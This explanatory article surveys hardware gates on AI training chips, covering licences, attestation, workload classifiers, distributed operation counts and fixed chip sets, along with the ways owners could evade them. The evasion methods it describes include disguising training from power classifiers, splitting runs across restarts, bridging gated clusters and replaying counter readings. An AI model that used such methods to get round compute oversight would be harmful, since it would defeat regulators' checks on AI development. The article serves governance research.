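# Hardware Mechanisms for Gating AI Training Computations

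## What a hardware gate on training is

A hardware gate on AI training is a mechanism in or around a computer chip that lets a computation run only while a stated condition holds, and that the chip's owner cannot easily switch off. The condition might be a valid permission from a regulator, a limit on the size of the job, or the presence of approved software. The chips are accelerators such as NVIDIA's data-center graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs, which specialise in the arithmetic used in AI. Training computes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and inference runs the finished model. The size of a training run is usually measured in floating-point arithmetic operations (FLOP).

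The usual reason for putting such a control in hardware, given in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), is that anyone can copy data and algorithms, whereas chips are physical objects and very few companies make the advanced ones. As of 2023, high-end AI chips were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced, so a rule aimed at them would leave nearly all other computing unaffected.

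Existing rules on large training runs depend on trusting developers. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, but regulators have no independent technical means of checking the figures developers report (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). A hardware gate would act earlier, by preventing unapproved runs.

In many designs, an outside party called the authoriser signs a digital message, called a licence, that allows the chip a limited amount of computation or time. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down. This kind of gate is called a deadman's switch. It doesn't need an "off" signal, so the owner can't avoid the limit by disconnecting the chip from the internet.

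### Reporting, locating and closing an account

Proposals for controlling AI hardware often put gates alongside mechanisms that only collect information, such as reporting. In a reporting mechanism, a meter on the chip counts something that tracks its workload, such as clock cycles, and the chip signs the total with its own secret key so that a regulator can confirm where the figure came from. The regulator may then fine the owner, but the computation has already happened. A gate can use the same meter, but it also needs a way to restrict the chip, or it would only report. O'Gara and colleagues divide a licensing mechanism into the licence, the meter and a "throttling action" that cuts the chip's performance when no valid licence is present.

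Locating a chip is also a form of reporting. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. Using several servers narrows the area. NVIDIA has built such a check into optional software, which estimates position from communication delays to NVIDIA's own servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require the software, Fleet Intelligence, for cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI computing. The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. It can help an auditor discover that a chip has gone missing, but a smuggled chip still works. Location would become a gate only if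 the chip stopped whenever it could not prove that it was in a permitted place, which is known as region locking.

A cloud provider can stop a customer's training by closing the customer's account, because the provider owns the machines and the customer has only a login. Ansari rates this as deployable today, and providers do it routinely. A company that runs its own data center has no account to lose, however, and a customer turned away by one provider can look for another in a more permissive country. A hardware gate is meant for owners who physically possess the chip, but it is much less mature. Ansari places off-switches embedded in hardware two steps below account closure on a four-step scale, among ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes.

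### One training step through the machine

Training repeats one short cycle a very large number of times. Before the first cycle, the accelerator has to start by loading its firmware, the low-level code stored on the device that sets up and runs its circuits. Startup is the earliest point to stop a run, since a chip that has not started cannot compute.

The server's main processor then uses a connection called PCIe to send the accelerator a batch of training examples and instructions for processing them. The design memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) proposes an interlock at this point that would make instructions pass through a separate secure processor before loading into the accelerator. The secure processor could estimate a job's size from its instructions and block the job before it began.

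The accelerator stores the training examples and the model's parameters in memory and moves them in pieces to its arithmetic units. A gate could slow only these transfers, leaving the arithmetic units intact but idle most of the time for lack of data.

The arithmetic units multiply large matrices, first to compute the model's predictions and then, working backward from the errors, to compute the gradients, which indicate how each parameter should change. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of logic that the chip needs to function. When a block's allowance runs out, it disables its piece of logic, and the resulting faults make the chip useless. In a milder version from a 2024 working paper by RAND, an American research organisation, the GPU drops to 1% of its computing performance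 when the licence expires, according to Ansari's summary.

The largest models need many thousands of accelerators working together. In data parallelism, a common arrangement, groups of chips process different examples and compute different gradients, which they must average before updating the parameters. Gradients travel between neighbouring chips over fast direct links, such as NVIDIA's NVLink, and over longer distances through network cards and switches. A gate on the links could limit how many chips each accelerator exchanges data with. It could also encrypt the traffic and supply the decryption keys only to an approved set of chips. Switches are harder to gate, because each one has information only about the devices plugged directly into it and may also carry traffic unrelated to AI. After the chips update the parameters, the next cycle begins. They also periodically send a copy of the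 model, called a checkpoint, back through PCIe to be saved.

Where the gate sits determines what else it blocks and how an owner might get around it. A gate on the arithmetic units stops all the chip's work, including inference and scientific simulation. A gate on the links lets a single chip work alone and mainly affects large jobs, but O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways around it. The owner can route data through PCIe and the server's main processor, which bypasses the restricted links but is somewhat slower. Or the owner can break the gate on a few devices and use them as a bridge to carry averaged gradients between clusters that are supposed to be separate. To defeat a gate on the arithmetic units, the owner would have to break into every chip they wanted to use.

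### Signatures, secure boot and attestation

A gate that depends on permission needs a way to tell a genuine licence from a forgery, which public-key signatures provide. They use two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that signs messages and a public key that can check signatures but not produce them. The chip needs to store only the authoriser's public key, so an owner who reads it still cannot forge a licence. To stop the owner from replacing it with a public key of his own, Petrie puts the key in mask ROM, a type of memory whose contents are fixed in the circuit's layout at the factory.

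If the chip accepted any licence with a valid signature, the owner could save one and reuse it indefinitely. A nonce, a number used only once, prevents this. The chip generates a fresh random number, the authoriser includes it in the signed licence, and the chip accepts only a licence that contains that number.

Secure boot applies the same kind of signature to firmware. When the power comes on, the device checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware and halts if the check fails. Like an old message, an early firmware release can still carry a valid signature after attackers have discovered a flaw in it. Rollback protection therefore stores the oldest acceptable version number in a counter that can only go up. Once an update raises the counter, the owner cannot go back to the flawed release.

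Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity, firmware or state. The device computes a short digital fingerprint of the code it has loaded and signs it with a private key that should never leave the hardware. A verifier then compares the fingerprint with the expected value. Some processors can also attest to particular programs by running them in a trusted execution environment, a section isolated from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the machine's administrators. This isolation has not always held. Ansari recounts how researchers repeatedly found weaknesses in Intel's SGX, a well-known trusted execution environment. Some weaknesses let an attacker infer secrets from side effects of the computation, and others let the attacker induce faults in the processor.

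Chipmakers developed most of these tools to protect a machine's user from other people, but a gate has to work against the user. O'Gara and colleagues stress this difference because the user is now the attacker, and he has the chip in his own building, where he can open it, interrupt its power or probe its circuits.

### Origins of the proposals

The idea of using these tools to regulate AI took shape over about ten months. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department asked for comment on technical controls as part of an update to its export rules for AI chips. One resulting proposal would have limited chips to less than 1 gigabyte per second when communicating outside an approved group. *Secure, Governable Chips*, published in January 2024 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, took the request as a sign of official interest. It proposed a security module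 on every high-performance data-center AI chip that would block the chip unless its firmware and, where required, its operating licence were up to date. RAND's working paper, published the same month by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, looked for technical features that might exempt a chip from export controls. It described both the expiring licence and a "fixed set" of chips that could exchange data at high speed only with one another. The flexHEG memo, from the summer of 2024, was more ambitious. Its secure processor would run general-purpose code, so that governments could change the rules without changing the hardware, and any attempt to open the device would permanently disable it. The memo predicted that a concerted effort could demonstrate prototypes by the end of 2025, but in April 2026 Ansari still listed flexHEG as having no working prototypes.

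### What accelerators on sale contain

CNAS found in 2024 that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA already had many of the features a gate would need, and that AI chips had some but not all parts of the architecture CNAS proposed. The detailed public evidence is mostly about NVIDIA. The evidence on the H100, a GPU from 2022, comes from Ansari's summary of the RAND paper and from O'Gara and colleagues. The evidence on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations comes from NVIDIA's May 2026 description of Fleet Intelligence.

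| Feature | Present on NVIDIA data-center GPUs | What a gate would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | H100 | A check for a licence as well as for signed firmware |
| Attestation | H100; Blackwell and Vera Rubin through Fleet Intelligence | A consequence on the chip when the check fails |
| Trusted execution environment | H100, for one GPU at a time | Coverage of a whole cluster |
| Encrypted traffic | H100, over PCIe | Encryption on the NVLink connections, for a gate on links |
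| Usage counters | H100, for FLOP, memory traffic, link traffic and power | Protection from tampering, and a maximum that a licence sets |
| Licence check that stops computation | None known | The mechanism itself |

Attestation shows that these features are far from a gate, because a GPU that fails the check keeps computing. A read-only software agent on the server collects measurements signed by a key on the GPU. NVIDIA's attestation service compares them with reference values that the company generates when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. The customer sees the result on a dashboard, daily or on demand. Fleet Intelligence offers this check on Blackwell and Vera Rubin but not on the H100's generation, although the H100 can produce attestation reports. Neither NVIDIA's description nor Ansari's account of the H100 mentions rollback protection, which a gate in firmware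 would need.

No accelerator on sale in December 2026 is publicly known to have a gate on training that an outside party controls. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025) states that its GPUs have no kill switches and should not have them, and the company repeated the denial in December 2025 when it introduced its monitoring software. NVIDIA has a commercial reason to say this, particularly since China's cybersecurity regulator questioned it about possible backdoors, but independent writers have reached the same view. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) lists licensing among the mechanisms that do not exist on current hardware. Sharma's newspaper column *'Kill switch'* (November 2026) warns that future chips may contain remote shut-offs, but he knows of no widely documented case in which NVIDIA, AMD or Intel has acknowledged disabling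 a deployed chip over an export violation. For accelerators from companies other than NVIDIA, the conclusion rests on these general statements, which are weaker evidence than technical documents would be.

Secure boot is the nearest thing to a gate on these chips, because it already lets the manufacturer control which firmware an H100 will load. CNAS suggested building on this with firmware updates that would put an early form of operating licence on exported chips. That could work only on chips whose existing firmware supports it, and an owner who never installed the update would keep an ungated chip. The commercial versions of these features are also not generally designed to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to close this gap.

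## Telling training apart from other work

The simplest gate blocks all work on the chip until an authoriser permits it. A more selective gate would block training and allow inference, scientific simulation and graphics, but it would need a way to recognise training.

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) argues for a simple licence that allows a chip to run for a set number of clock cycles. Every AI chip can count clock cycles, whatever it is working on, so it never has to classify its work. Petrie estimates that this simplicity would let engineers build a proof of concept in firmware in about three months and a more robust version in six.

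Blocking the whole chip is simple, but it burdens lawful users. A company that only serves a finished model needs a licence just as a company that trains one does, and its service stops if the licence arrives late. Petrie suggests that licence applications could include the intended use, but a chip licensed for inference would train models just as well, so the authoriser must either trust the applicant or have a way to check.

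Some proposed rules depend on telling training apart from other work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites a proposed international agreement that would restrict large training runs and allow inference. In 2024, nobody knew whether such a rule could be enforced. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) listed reliably sorting work into training, inference and non-AI computing as an unsolved problem. Several experiments in 2026 have partly solved it.

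### Physical differences between training and inference

A training step runs a forward pass to make predictions, a backward pass to compute gradients and an optimizer update to produce new parameters. Inference runs only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so Rahman and Tajdari reason that training uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text. A developer can spread that energy use over a longer time but can't avoid it. But an outside monitor usually doesn't know how much text a chip has processed, so it can't apply the ratio directly and has to look for other signs of training.

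What a chip keeps in memory is one sign of whether it is training a model. Each layer of the model produces intermediate results, called activations, during the forward pass. The backward pass uses them again, so a training chip has to store or recompute them. It also holds gradients and the optimizer's running statistics. In inference, the chip can discard a layer's activations once the next layer has used them, though it keeps some data about the text so far.

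Traffic between chips can also indicate training, because only training requires them to exchange gradients. But a large model spread over several chips produces traffic between them during inference too.

Training also shows in a data center's power draw. In a large training run, all the chips compute at the same time, then wait together while gradients travel between them. The data center's power draw therefore rises and falls about once a second, dropping roughly 30% during communication, according to the published measurements on which the model in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) is based. The requests in an inference server's batch change constantly, so its power draw fluctuates without a steady rhythm. On a single chip, the optimizer update stands out most. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo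 and Kulp, 2026) attributes this to memory speed, which limits the update and briefly lowers the chip's power draw.

Cloud providers already collect some of these signals. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) interviewed six providers for *Governing Through the Cloud* and found that they often record power use, network traffic and how busy each accelerator is, but can't normally inspect a customer's code or data. A monitor attached to the accelerator could collect more. In *Part II* of their series on flexHEG, Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest plugging a separate processor into a spare PCIe slot, from which it could read the accelerator's memory. They warn that a sophisticated owner might falsify the data, because it passes through several other components before reaching the processor.

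A gate might also use these physical differences to slow one kind of work without having to recognise it. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) simulated an NVIDIA A100 GPU running the two stages of inference: prefill, which processes the whole prompt at once, and decode, which generates the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They restricted the L2 cache, a store of recently used data that the whole chip shares. Making the cache eight times slower to respond cut decode speed by 80% and barely affected prefill. Shrinking it to an eighth of its size cut prefill speed by up to 80% and barely affected decode. Ma and Forzani did not simulate training, but because training multiplies large matrices much as prefill does, a restriction that slowed training would probably slow prefill too.

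### The 95% figure

The accuracy figure policy papers cite most often, 95%, comes from work on the Supercloud computing cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Ansari describes it as accuracy in identifying AI training, but the experiment did not test that.

In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) ran and labelled 3,430 jobs, all of them training runs, using ten well-known kinds of neural network in 26 variants. The challenge was to identify which network a job was training from the hardware's sensor readings. Their classifiers used about a minute of readings from each GPU, covering utilisation, memory, temperature and power. In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) divided each full recording into segments and gave the classifier the average or the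 variability of each segment. This raised the best accuracy to just over 95%, from 90% with a short excerpt.

The result shows that ordinary GPU sensors carry detailed information about the work a GPU is doing. It can't show how well they distinguish training from inference or simulation, because the labelled data contained no inference or simulation. The test may also have been too easy, because Weiss and colleagues split 19,481 GPU recordings at random into a training set and a test set. Many jobs had used several GPUs, so recordings from the same job could end up in both sets.

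Heim and colleagues add that researchers mostly generated such data themselves, on few hardware configurations and with more standardised software than real customers use. The people running the labelled jobs were also not trying to hide anything.

### Classifiers tested against disguise

Rahman and Tajdari ran the test that the Supercloud data could not support. They recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and non-AI work on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from laptop chips to the B200 data-center GPU. Once a second, they read nine counters built into the GPUs, including power, temperature, memory use and PCIe traffic. Their classifier, a random forest that combines the votes of 400 decision trees, separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy on 30-second windows from runs not used to train it.

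They then spent five rounds designing new ways to disguise training as other work, retraining the classifier on the results each time. To test how it would handle unforeseen disguises, they withheld one family of disguises at a time from its training data. Average accuracy on the withheld families was 95.2%, excluding disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier's inner workings. Accuracy on those was between 43% and 87%. Training spread over several GPUs was easier to catch, and the classifier detected at least 99.6% of it.

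All these results depend on the counter readings being genuine. The owner normally controls the software that reads the counters, and could replay readings from a permitted job. A gate that relied on the counters would need a protected path from the sensor to the classifier, which Rahman and Tajdari list as a requirement but did not build.

An inspector's own probe avoids this weakness. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and took ten million readings a second. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on AI models that were not in its training data. They also tried four disguises, which broke up the optimizer update, slowed the work or mixed training with inference. Each disguise reduced training speed by 28–69%. A classifier trained on three of the disguises caught the fourth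 at least 99% of the time, except for a diluted form of low-rank adaptation, a method that trains only a small set of added parameters. It caught that disguise 48–88% of the time, depending on the AI model. After the researchers added a rule to detect the brief power dip of the optimizer update, that rose to at least 98%. They wrote the rule after studying this disguise, so its success is weaker evidence that it would catch new ones.

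In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) trains a classifier only on permitted work, namely an idle GPU and declared inference, so it needs no examples of cheating. The classifier flags anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the windows containing training, including training under five disguises. When training alternated with declared inference, it caught all 188 training episodes, typically within three seconds. The method suits a chip with a narrow declared purpose, but a research cluster whose users run new kinds of simulation every week would keep producing patterns the classifier had never seen.

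These three experiments used real hardware, though mostly single GPUs or single servers. The evidence for whole data centers comes from simulation. A detector by Kimpson and colleagues tracks the once-a-second rhythm that training creates in a facility's power draw, even as the rhythm speeds up or slows down. It found at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute windows, with false alarms in 1% of windows without a large training run. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per update hid training well. The most effective version hid training in 73% of windows, but in small training experiments it needed 93% more computation to reach the same result. The simulation did not include a large battery between the chips and the meter, which could also flatten the rhythm.

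### Reinforcement learning

Early in training, a language model learns to predict existing text, so nearly all the computation goes into the three-phase step. But in reinforcement learning, which developers usually apply later, the model first writes many attempts at a task, such as a mathematics problem, and a grading program scores them. An update then makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Writing the attempts is inference, so the chips do the same work as when the model answers customers.

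Learning from a token takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as generating it. Generation would therefore account for about a quarter of the run's arithmetic if the model learned once from every token it generated. Its share of the chips' time is larger, because decode leaves the arithmetic units idle while data moves from memory, and the share grows further if the developer discards some of the attempts.

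Developers can also put generation and learning on separate chips. The generating chips then do only inference and occasionally receive new parameters, so a gate on one of them would have no backward pass to detect. Recognising the learning chips would still be enough to stop the run, but there are fewer of them, and a regulator who counted only their work would underestimate the run's size. Regulators would also have to decide whether generation counts as training. They can't tell from a chip's power draw whether the text it produces will go to a customer or be used as training data.

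No published classifier appears to have been tested on this case. Rahman and Tajdari's catalogue of ordinary training runs includes supervised training and fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. The nearest substitute is their disguised training, some of which mixed learning with two to twenty times as much inference. Classifiers trained only on ordinary work detected 52–60% of the disguises in that round, and hardened ones detected 87–100%, even when they had not been trained on the particular disguise. This suggests that bursts of learning on a shared chip remain detectable if the classifier's designers expect them. Detection would be harder with the facility meter, because a run that generates text for minutes between updates shows the training rhythm only part of the time.

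### NVIDIA's mining limiter

The closest precedent in actual use is NVIDIA's Lite Hash Rate limiter, which slowed cryptocurrency mining on gaming cards. In early 2021 Ethereum miners were buying cards that NVIDIA wanted to sell to gamers. Miners repeat one fixed calculation, called a hash, and a card's earnings depend on its hash rate, the number of hashes it completes per second. In February 2021 NVIDIA announced the limiter for its new GeForce RTX 3060. The card's driver, the software a computer uses to control it, would detect specific attributes of the Ethereum algorithm and cut the hash rate by about half. Games would still run at full speed.

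NVIDIA did not publish the attributes its limiter used to detect Ethereum mining, but mining used memory in a distinctive way. Each hash required many reads from scattered places in a data set of several gigabytes, which few games do. The driver, the chip and the card's firmware performed a cryptographic handshake to keep owners from removing the limiter.

The card went on sale on 25 February. Less than three weeks later, in mid-March, NVIDIA released a test driver for developers that mistakenly contained internal code. With this driver, the RTX 3060 could mine at full speed in some configurations, despite the limiter. NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but copies were circulating and the cards continued to accept it.

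In May 2021 NVIDIA announced a revised limiter for newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, sold under the Lite Hash Rate label. This version was harder to bypass. By August, mining programs had recovered about 70% of the full hash rate, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that reached full speed on most of the limited cards. Ethereum stopped using mining four months later.

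The March driver was genuine NVIDIA software, so the handshake accepted it. Petrie describes the same danger for licensing firmware without rollback protection. He expects a gate on the whole chip to be easier to build than the mining limiter, because it would not have to distinguish between kinds of work.

A gate on training alone would have to recognise a workload that is harder to identify than the Ethereum mining NVIDIA restricted. Miners could not alter the hash, because the Ethereum network would have rejected the results, but a developer can reorganise training in many ways and still get a useful model. The owner's incentives also differ, because a miner profited from each card he unlocked, even if it regained only part of its speed, while the developer of a very large model needs thousands of chips to work in sync.

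### False alarms and missed training

A false alarm leads to an inquiry if the classifier only sends reports, but if it controls a gate, the false alarm halts lawful work, such as a weather simulation or a hospital's diagnostic model. A miss lets training continue, possibly unnoticed. Adjusting the classifier's threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other, and Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator looking for secret training would accept more false alarms than a cloud company would. Heim and colleagues thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high for a classifier that only sent reports to a regulator.

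How many alarms are false depends heavily on how rare forbidden training is. Let *p* be the share of jobs that are forbidden training, *r* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of lawful jobs that it flags by mistake. The proportion of alarms that are correct is then

*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected 98.90% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. Suppose a gate with these error rates classifies 10,000 jobs once each, and all the training among them is forbidden.

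| Forbidden training among 10,000 jobs | Caught | Missed | Lawful jobs halted | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,945 | 55 | 153 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 989 | 11 | 275 | 78% |
| 100 | 99 | 1 | 303 | 25% |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 306 | 3% |

With 100 forbidden jobs, the gate would catch 99 and also halt 303 lawful ones, so about three in four alarms would be false. For nine in ten alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.11%, roughly 1/28 of the measured rate. More than half of the runs in the experiment were training, which makes the gate's alarms look far more reliable than they would be where forbidden training is rare.

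A real gate would also classify each job many times. The 3.06% rate applies to 30-second windows, and a day contains 2,880 of them. If the errors were spread evenly, the gate would stop a chip doing lawful work about 88 times a day. The errors probably cluster on jobs that resemble training, and those jobs would hardly be able to run. Kimpson's newer classifier raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on a GPU. At that rate, 10,000 separately monitored GPUs would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, although one alarm is too little data to estimate a rate reliably.

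Waiting for more evidence reduces these errors. Kimpson and colleagues compare each five-minute window with 5,000 simulated windows of permitted work. Each new window gets a score of 1/(2√*q*), where *q* is approximately the fraction of simulated windows that look at least as much like training. The test raises an alarm when the product of all the scores exceeds 1,000. An average permitted window has a *q* of 0.5 and a score of about 0.7, which shrinks the product. A window that looks more like training than all 5,000 simulated windows has a score of about 35, so two of these at the start of monitoring are enough to raise an alarm. In 2,000 simulated days of permitted work, the test raised three false alarms.

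Disguised training can continue during the delay. Against the most effective disguise, the test flagged 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. For nearly all the rest, the evidence did not build up on average, so watching for longer would not have helped.

Collecting more evidence doesn't help the detector distinguish training from lawful work that has the same rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues name servers dedicated to prefill and the bulk evaluation of models as possible examples. The longer such a job runs, the more confidently the detector misclassifies it as training. An authoriser would have to approve these jobs individually, so their owners would need the permission that a selective gate was meant to spare them.

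## Limiting the size of a training run

A gate could limit the size of every job, so that it would not need to recognise which jobs are training. In comments to the US Commerce Department, CNAS (2024) estimated that training a cutting-edge general-purpose model cost-effectively takes thousands to tens of thousands of export-controlled chips. The limit could apply to the number of operations that go into a result or to the number of chips that exchange data at high speed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes both in its "Compute Pause Button", a proposed set of controls for halting the largest training runs worldwide.

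Any fixed limit on operations weakens as training methods improve. Robi Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* uses an estimate that training methods become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train today would take about 10<sup>25</sup> in two years. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel adjust the threshold when a new model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less computation than before. The gate would therefore need a limit that the authoriser can change after the chip is sold.

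### Counting operations across chips

An accelerator can count its own operations, and the H100 already does. But a run on 10,000 accelerators produces a separate count for each one, and the owner decides how to describe the work those counts represent. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer who falsely reports that 80% of a data center is doing inference and 20% is training, when the whole facility is working on one large run.

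Their solution is to attach the count to the data. An interlock, through which all of an accelerator's data passes, keeps a log of the operations that could have contributed to the data the accelerator holds. It works as follows:

1. The owner switches each accelerator off for long enough to erase its memory, then switches it on again.
2. The interlock generates a new session ID for the accelerator and sets its count to zero.
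3. As the accelerator works, the interlock updates this count in its log, which has a separate entry for every source of data.
4. When the accelerator sends data to another accelerator, the interlock sends its entire log first.
5. The receiving interlock adds any sources that its own log lacks. Where both logs list the same source, it keeps the larger count.

When data arrives from accelerator *j*, interlock *i* replaces *L*<sub>i</sub>(*s*), its count for source *s*, with max(*L*<sub>i</sub>(*s*), *L*<sub>j</sub>(*s*)). The larger count is the more recent one because a source's count never falls. The total number of operations behind a piece of data is the sum of the log's entries.

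Separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. The true total is 3,000, but a single running tally would give 5,000.

| Event | Single tally | Log with an entry for each source |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A's log: A 2,000 |
| B receives the result and performs 1,000 | B: 2,000 + 1,000 = 3,000 | B's log: A 2,000, B 1,000 |
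| A receives B's result | A: 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 | A's log: A 2,000, B 1,000 (total 3,000) |

The log includes all work that could have influenced the data, even if it did not. If two unrelated jobs exchange a single message, each job's log will therefore include the other's earlier work from then on. The log can also undercount when an accelerator sends a long stream of data while still computing, because the log is sent at the front of the stream and goes out of date. The interlock allows for this by adding some future operations to the count, and it cuts off the stream if the accelerator exceeds them.

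Each accelerator's entry in the log takes 16 bytes for the session ID and 12 bytes for the count, plus one bit to distinguish accelerators from outside data. A log covering a million accelerators is about 28 megabytes (MB), which Petrie and Aarne round to 30 MB. They consider this insignificant next to the gigabytes that accelerators typically send one another. Sending 30 MB takes about 0.03 milliseconds over NVLink, at 900 gigabytes per second (GB/s), and about 0.23 milliseconds over PCIe, at 128 GB/s.

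The log adds 3% to a 1 GB message but makes a 10 MB message four times as large. When developers split individual layers of a model between chips, the chips exchange many smaller messages during each training step, so the logs could take up more of the link than the data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that intermediate devices could combine the counts for groups of accelerators. This would shorten the log, but an accelerator that belonged to two groups could have its work counted twice.

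Distributed counting exists only as a design. Ansari writes that on-chip metering in general still needs research and lacks working prototypes. He considers the H100's existing counters the cheapest starting point but the weakest against a determined owner, because NVIDIA designed them for debugging and firmware can access them.

### Splitting a run into unrelated pieces

A limit on each run gives developers a reason to divide a large run into smaller ones. A developer could train up to the limit, save the model, restart the chips with their counts at zero, and then load the saved model into a "new" run as though it were ordinary training data. The developer could also run several pieces in parallel and pass gradients, disguised as outside data, between them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes a version of this in which a developer rents chips from several cloud providers,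 each of which hosts only part of the run. The providers would struggle to detect this without sharing information.

Honest developers also need to save and reload models, for example after a hardware failure. In Petrie and Aarne's design, data leaving the system can carry a signed certificate containing its log, which lets a restarted run continue from the old count. A cheating developer would discard the certificate, so the interlock must treat any data without one as suspect.

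The interlock records the amount of such data and its digital fingerprint. The developer then has to show where the data came from or how old it is. An auditor could check its origin by inspecting random samples and signing the fingerprint if the data appears to be human-made. An auditor or a public blockchain could establish its age by confirming that the same fingerprint existed at an earlier date. Small amounts could enter without either check, but the log would keep a running total.

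The age requirement slows down a developer who chains runs together. In Petrie and Aarne's example, with a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and a delay of three months, reaching 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would require ten restarts and take at least 30 months. For pieces running in parallel, they suggest that a delay of a few seconds could be enough, because ordinary training exchanges gradients about once a second. The interlock could impose this delay by holding incoming data in a buffer.

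A three-month delay would also affect lawful work. A developer could not train on last week's news without an audit, and a model could not learn from live websites or users except within the small allowance for unexplained data.

### Fixed sets and the 1 GB/s limit

RAND's "fixed set" limits the number of connected chips without needing to count their operations. As O'Gara and colleagues describe it, the chips come assembled in a pod with a much slower connection to the outside. The chips check for unauthorised changes, such as modified firmware or an additional chip, and stop working if they find any.

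In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the example of a fixed set of up to 256 accelerators whose data transfer with the outside would be capped at 1 GB/s in at least one direction. The accelerators would identify one another with cryptographic signatures, using private keys stored in tamper-proof hardware. BIS was considering whether to exempt such products from its export controls, since buyers could still train small and medium-sized models. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, later proposed fixed sets as a possible security feature for exported chips.

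Limiting data transfer in one direction is enough to slow ordinary training, because each set has to both send its own gradients and receive the average. If the limit applied only to outgoing data, the owner could still load training data quickly.

A truly isolated set of chips would be too small for the largest training runs. At 40% of their peak speed, 256 H100s would take about 114 days to perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, three years to perform 10<sup>25</sup> and 31 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup>. But a limit on the number of chips becomes weaker as chips get faster. The same number of NVIDIA's newer GB200s would perform 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about 17 months.

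Hardware failures are a practical problem for a permanently fixed set of chips. Robi Rahman cites Meta's training of Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, during which hardware failed 419 times in 54 days. At that rate, a set of 256 would have a failure about every eight days. O'Gara and colleagues list how to replace broken chips securely as an open question. They also describe a more flexible design, an "adjustable cap", in which each chip can communicate with a limited number of others and the authoriser can change that limit.

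Encrypting the traffic and giving the keys only to approved chips could enforce either design. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take roughly 3% of the chip's computing power. In their protocol, each accelerator uses one key for all its recipients, so an attacker who broke into one device could read the traffic of every chip that sends data to it.

### Training with little communication

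The 1 GB/s limit relies on chips needing to communicate constantly during training. If several sets of chips each hold a full copy of a model with 100 billion parameters, and each gradient takes two bytes, a set has to send 200 GB after every step, which takes 200 seconds at 1 GB/s. If the step itself takes one second, the chips spend more than 99% of their time waiting.

A family of methods called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, removes most of this traffic. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for *H* steps without contacting the others. If the groups started with shared parameters *θ* and group *m* has reached *θ*<sub>m</sub>, they calculate the average change across all *M* groups:

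Δ = (1/*M*) Σ<sub>m</sub> (*θ* − *θ*<sub>m</sub>).

They use Δ like an ordinary gradient to update the shared parameters, and then start another *H* steps. In the example above, exchanging data every 100 steps would mean 200 seconds of communication for every 100 seconds of work. Developers can also compress the data. With the 146-fold compression that Covenant-72B's developers achieved, the exchange would take 1.4 seconds, and the chips would be working almost 99% of the time. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in fragments while training continues, which avoids much of the remaining delay.

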